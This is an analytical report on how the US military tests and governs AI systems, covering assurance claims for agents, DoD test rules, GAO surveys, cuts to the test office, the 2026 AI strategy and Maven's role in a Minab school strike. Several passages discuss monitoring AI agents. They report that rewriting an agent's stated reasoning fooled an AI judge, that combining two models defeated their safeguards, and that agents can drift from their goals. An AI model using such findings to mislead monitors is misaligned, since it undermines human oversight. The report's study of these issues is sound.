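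An assurance case can fail because the argument linking the evidence to the claim is flawed, even if the claim and the evidence are both sound. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest ten narrower claims that testers could try to support.

| Group | What testers would try to show |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | 1. The agent has a limited role and context in which people may trust it. |
| | 2. Reviewers can recognize an unsafe or invalid plan even if the final answer looks acceptable. |
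| | 3. Software checks high-consequence actions against set rules before the agent commits to them. |
| Stability | 4. Testers can tell a real change in behavior from ordinary variation between runs. |
| | 5. They can trace the change to its source and judge whether it is a justified change of priorities or drift. |
| | 6. Authorized corrections reach everything that depends on the faulty information, in time for the mission. |
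| Composability | 7. Testers have re-established their confidence in the components for the whole assembly, and can measure and explain any differences. |
| | 8. Testers can observe and characterize what passes between agents. |
| | 9. They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. |
| | 10. They can detect and characterize capabilities or goals that emerge only in the assembly. |

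Testers can already start testing many of these claims. For the fourth, they can run the agent many times from the same starting memory and measure how much the results vary. For the ninth, they can plant a known error in one agent's message and trace it through the other agents. The second is harder to test because people cannot read every step of thousands of runs. Another AI model can read them, but it needs testing too. In work the study cites, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

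Some experimental evidence supports testing the assembled system separately from its components. The study cites work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who tried to get unsafe outputs from two models. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone, but a combination of the two produced unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time. Because the figure comes from a deliberate attack on one pair of models, it is not an estimate for a military system, but it does show that models that test well individually can be unsafe when combined.

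The 2024 frameworks already address part of the objection. They distinguish the model from the system, so a program that follows them will not treat a model's score as proof about the whole system. The first framework includes drift monitoring, and the CDAO page calls for monitoring throughout a system's working life. The framework on people covers trust and workload, which gives testers a starting point for assessing supervisability. Richard and colleagues set supervisability aside and derived no claims for it. They also excluded conventional machine learning from their analysis, so their objection does not apply to the detector.

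Testers lack some of the methods they would need to carry out this advice on an agent. The study found that monitoring is more mature for changes in data than for changes in an agent's behavior. Retesting usually follows a new software release, and there is no established way to set a new baseline for a system that has changed without a release. There is also no standard test for whether an agent has drifted from its goal. An order to move a unit can look the same whether the agent is responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent.

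This argument is strong, but it is mostly inferred from how agents work and what the methods assume. Richard and colleagues ran no tests on a military agent, and they found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programs may also have solved problems that the public documents leave open. Still, the reasoning is hard to dispute for the naval agent, because the memory that makes the agent useful also makes its test results go out of date.

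Where testers cannot produce the evidence, the study recommends setting conditions under which each result expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the naval agent, a result might expire after two weeks at sea, or as soon as an ally connects a new network. Someone would then have to retest the agent or take it out of service, possibly in the middle of an operation.

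## Whether this work reaches fielded weapons

The CDAO offers its frameworks and Toolkit as advice, so they affect a weapon only if someone with authority over it adopts them. The main formal routes are Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the operational test office's December 2024 manual, both of which programs must follow. A February 2025 guidebook for developmental testing repeats much of the CDAO's advice without making it compulsory.

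### Who can stop a weapon

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most of them before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, officials at the first review must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else get new orders or break off. At this review, they also examine the test plans. At the second, they check that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

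In this review, a project must show how it will stay consistent with the ethical principles before it can proceed. But the review covers only a narrow class of weapons. Many AI-enabled systems only recommend a target and leave the choice to a person, and these systems do not normally need review. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Other officials have power over a wider range of weapons. By law, a major weapons program cannot enter full production until it has completed operational testing, and the director of the operational test office must approve the test plan first. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programs. Each program also has an official who decides whether it may enter its next stage.

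Under the Department of Defense manual, the CDAO sets policy on how to write testable requirements, issues guidance on methods and helps coordinate shared tools. It cannot reject a test plan or hold back a weapon. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can reject some test strategies. That move, which the Congressional Research Service called a demotion, may therefore have brought the office's advice closer to someone who can enforce it.

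### What the manual and the guidebook add

A program's test strategy must "document and demonstrate" alignment with the five ethical principles, and the manual refers testers to the Toolkit, a voluntary questionnaire, for specifics. This gives the Toolkit some authority, but the manual sets no passing score for any of the principles.

Its rules on data are more concrete. Testers must keep an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no items with the training data. The set must represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and account for faulty inputs. For the truck detector, that might mean trucks in snow, trucks under netting and video from a dirty lens. The program manager must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers help write that access into contracts, which is the kind of term the Pathway called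 for. The test strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings that might require new tests.

As issued in 2024, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own choices. The operational test office intended to add them once test methods matured. Until it does, programs must follow the manual's rules for a model that detects trucks but not for a chatbot that suggests which trucks to attack.

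A learned model can fail at scattered points within its normal range, so good average performance can hide a dangerous fault. The guidebook's most useful addition is its advice on finding such faults. It tells testers to measure average performance by conventional sampling, then search for the worst failures with adversarial tests, using each result to choose the next input. If the detector misses a truck at dusk, for example, testers would vary the light, the angle and the truck's color to find out how far the problem extends.

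Designers can also limit the damage from such failures with runtime assurance, in which software monitors the model while it runs and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when the input looks unfamiliar. Testers must then also check that the monitor detects unfamiliar input, that the switch happens in time and that the backup can do the job.

### Where AI guidance drops out of the buying process

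Programs that mainly build software generally use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a buying process designed for frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical programs through the pathway's planning phase. One combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights and serves as a control, since a gap in guidance that affects both programs is not specific to AI. At five points, including data rights, test design and human oversight, they rated official guidance on what the program should produce or decide as explicit, partial or absent.

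The process handled modular software development and general cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's behavior to its origins, detecting drift and deciding when to retrain. Much of the missing advice exists in supplementary documents such as the Pathway, the Toolkit and the 2024 frameworks, but it is not built into the plans a program must write to get approval. For instance, the rules help the targeting program protect its data and negotiate rights to it, but they do not specify how accurate the labels must be or what the vendor must hand over for retraining. A program could satisfy every rule and still be unable to retrain its own model two years later.

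Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the process for AI, with more specific content in the required plans. Their ratings are judgments about documents, and they did not follow a real program. Their list of principal documents also omits the operational testing manual, which does require a monitoring plan and access to training data, so they may understate the requirements. The CDAO was also working on the problem. GAO reported that, as of May 2025, the office had drafted a decision aid on adopting AI, which was still in internal review, and planned guidance on access to training data.

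### Ten uses of AI

The best public evidence on projects comes from the GAO, which surveyed ten components about one use of AI each between June 12 and August 14, 2025. Bot Mutiny lists them as the five military services under the department, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies. At least some of the uses involved weapons. The GAO names automatic target recognition among its examples, and an NPR photo caption mentions weapons for target recognition and seeing through camouflage.

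| Question | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did. |
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not. |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know. |
| Had the component taken a step toward the governance tenet? | All ten had taken at least one. |
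| Did its guidance set up oversight bodies? | Nine had done this or started to. |

The components had made more progress on oversight bodies than on the requirements for individual projects. Testers measure a system against its requirements, so if none of the requirements reflects the tenets, a system can pass every test without anyone checking, for instance, whether its operators can detect unintended behavior. The answers on risk are harder to interpret, because an office that has identified no operational risks may not have looked for them.

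Some of the projects were at an early stage, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, so their teams may not yet have decided on monitoring. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Czyz also explained that the tenets have limited force because they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". NPR does not match the answers to particular projects, so it is unclear from its article whether the target recognition weapons were among the three uses whose respondents did not know if anyone would monitor the outputs.

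The respondents also described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps respondent told the GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This seriously limits their use for weapons, because the imagery and targets are often classified and teams need to run the tools where they keep that data. The proprietary company models that the Air Force complained about cause a similar problem, because testers cannot inspect them.

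The GAO cautioned that its sample cannot show how common any of these problems are. The sample covered ten of at least 378 AI uses that the department had counted by February 2026. EconoTimes reported that officials thought the true total was probably higher.

### Cuts to the operational test office

While the GAO was preparing its survey, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was shrinking the operational test office, which wrote the testing manual. In May 2025 he ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

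The office also oversees fewer weapons. Defense News reports that its list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the removals, which fits the earlier totals less well.) The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to 3.8, before counting the lost contractors.

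The gap is widest for weapons the department buys through its "middle tier" process, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts, and its formal mandate does not explicitly cover this process. Its staff warned the GAO that the military services could use the process to avoid legally required testing. The staff also said they had been given more programs, some in fields they did not know well.

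The reorganization abolished the small directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and for AI that loss may matter more than the totals. Judging by its remit, the directorate would probably have led the effort to extend the manual to generative AI. The office also set up new units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most of the rest.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. It drew on staffing data, documents and interviews, and identified no weapon to which this had happened, though a year may be too short for a case to emerge. The report made no recommendations, but raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programs.

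### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force and puts speed ahead of most other aims. It sets a target of fielding new models within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The board could not waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons, but many of the manual's AI-specific rules, such as the one on independent test data, are the department's own and might be easier to waive.

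Thirty days is not much time for the testing Pinelis and Elliott had in mind. A test team can run a new model through an automated harness in a day or two if the test data is ready. But finding out whether analysts trust the model too much requires analysts, a realistic exercise and time to study the results. A short deadline therefore favors the first of Pinelis's four pillars over the other three, unless the department keeps testing after fielding the model.

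The strategy also changes what Responsible AI means. In the Pathway, it was a way to apply the ethical principles throughout a system's life. GAO reports that under the new strategy it means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". These constraints are a vendor's terms, such as a ban on using its model in certain weapons. Removing them lets the department use a model for more purposes but doesn't show that the model works well for them. The strategy also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it.

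Hegseth did not abolish the ethical principles, and in October 2026 the GAO still described them as the basis of Responsible AI. But he ordered the CDAO to align existing AI policy with the strategy, so the rules that connect the principles to weapons may change.

### The arguments over speed

Hegseth argues that delay also leads to deaths. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Defense News reported. He meant that the department should accept more failures in buying weapons so that troops do not have to fight with outdated ones. In a January speech at SpaceX, he argued that the danger of moving too slowly in military AI outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He justified his order on the test office more narrowly, saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there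 and that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The claim of redundancy has some basis, since program offices and the military services run their own tests, and another layer of review can repeat their work. Slow review is also a particular problem for AI, because a better model may have come out by the time testers finish with the old one.

Critics reply that troops also bear the risk of a faulty weapon. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging" and warned that they would expose troops and taxpayers to untested systems. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the AI strategy's 90-day deadline for setting benchmarks unrealistic. The same critic asked whether the agency that produced the data, the CDAO that ordered its release or the contractor would be responsible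 if someone misused an AI model trained on intelligence data. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. Having fewer independent testers would make that conflict of interest harder to control, since the military services that run the remaining tests also want their weapons fielded.

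Neither side has much data. In these accounts, Hegseth gives a figure for the money saved but none for how long the test office had delayed weapons, and the critics cite no weapon that failed because of the cuts. Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. On the present evidence, the critics have the better argument about AI. Removing duplicate reviews would save time and do little harm, but the cuts also removed people who checked weapons that no other independent office covers, while test methods for the newest models were still immature.

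### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines several sources of intelligence to support targeting and other decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Marine Corps, Coast Guard Lay Groundwork for AI Operations*. The system became the most prominent test of military AI in the field when the US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

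One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but these remain allegations because the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but no public evidence shows what part Claude played in this strike, if any.

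Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school. Software that displays the record correctly has not malfunctioned, and testing the model alone would not reveal the error. To catch such errors, testers would have to plant outdated records in a realistic exercise and count how many the staff notice before approving a strike.

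They would also have to run the exercise at wartime pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a careful check of each target takes 20 minutes, about 14 people would have to work all 24 hours without a break. Planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war, but those checks also go out of date.

Much of this falls outside the department's rules. Maven does not need the senior review for autonomous weapons as long as a person approves each strike. The testing manual covers image detectors like Maven's if the department bought them through its regular acquisition system, but it does not cover generative models such as Claude. Pinelis's team tested Maven's early models, some of them with users. No public report appears to show how anyone tested the version used in Iran, with its new software, its language model and the staff who had to keep up with it. Test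 results may exist but be classified.
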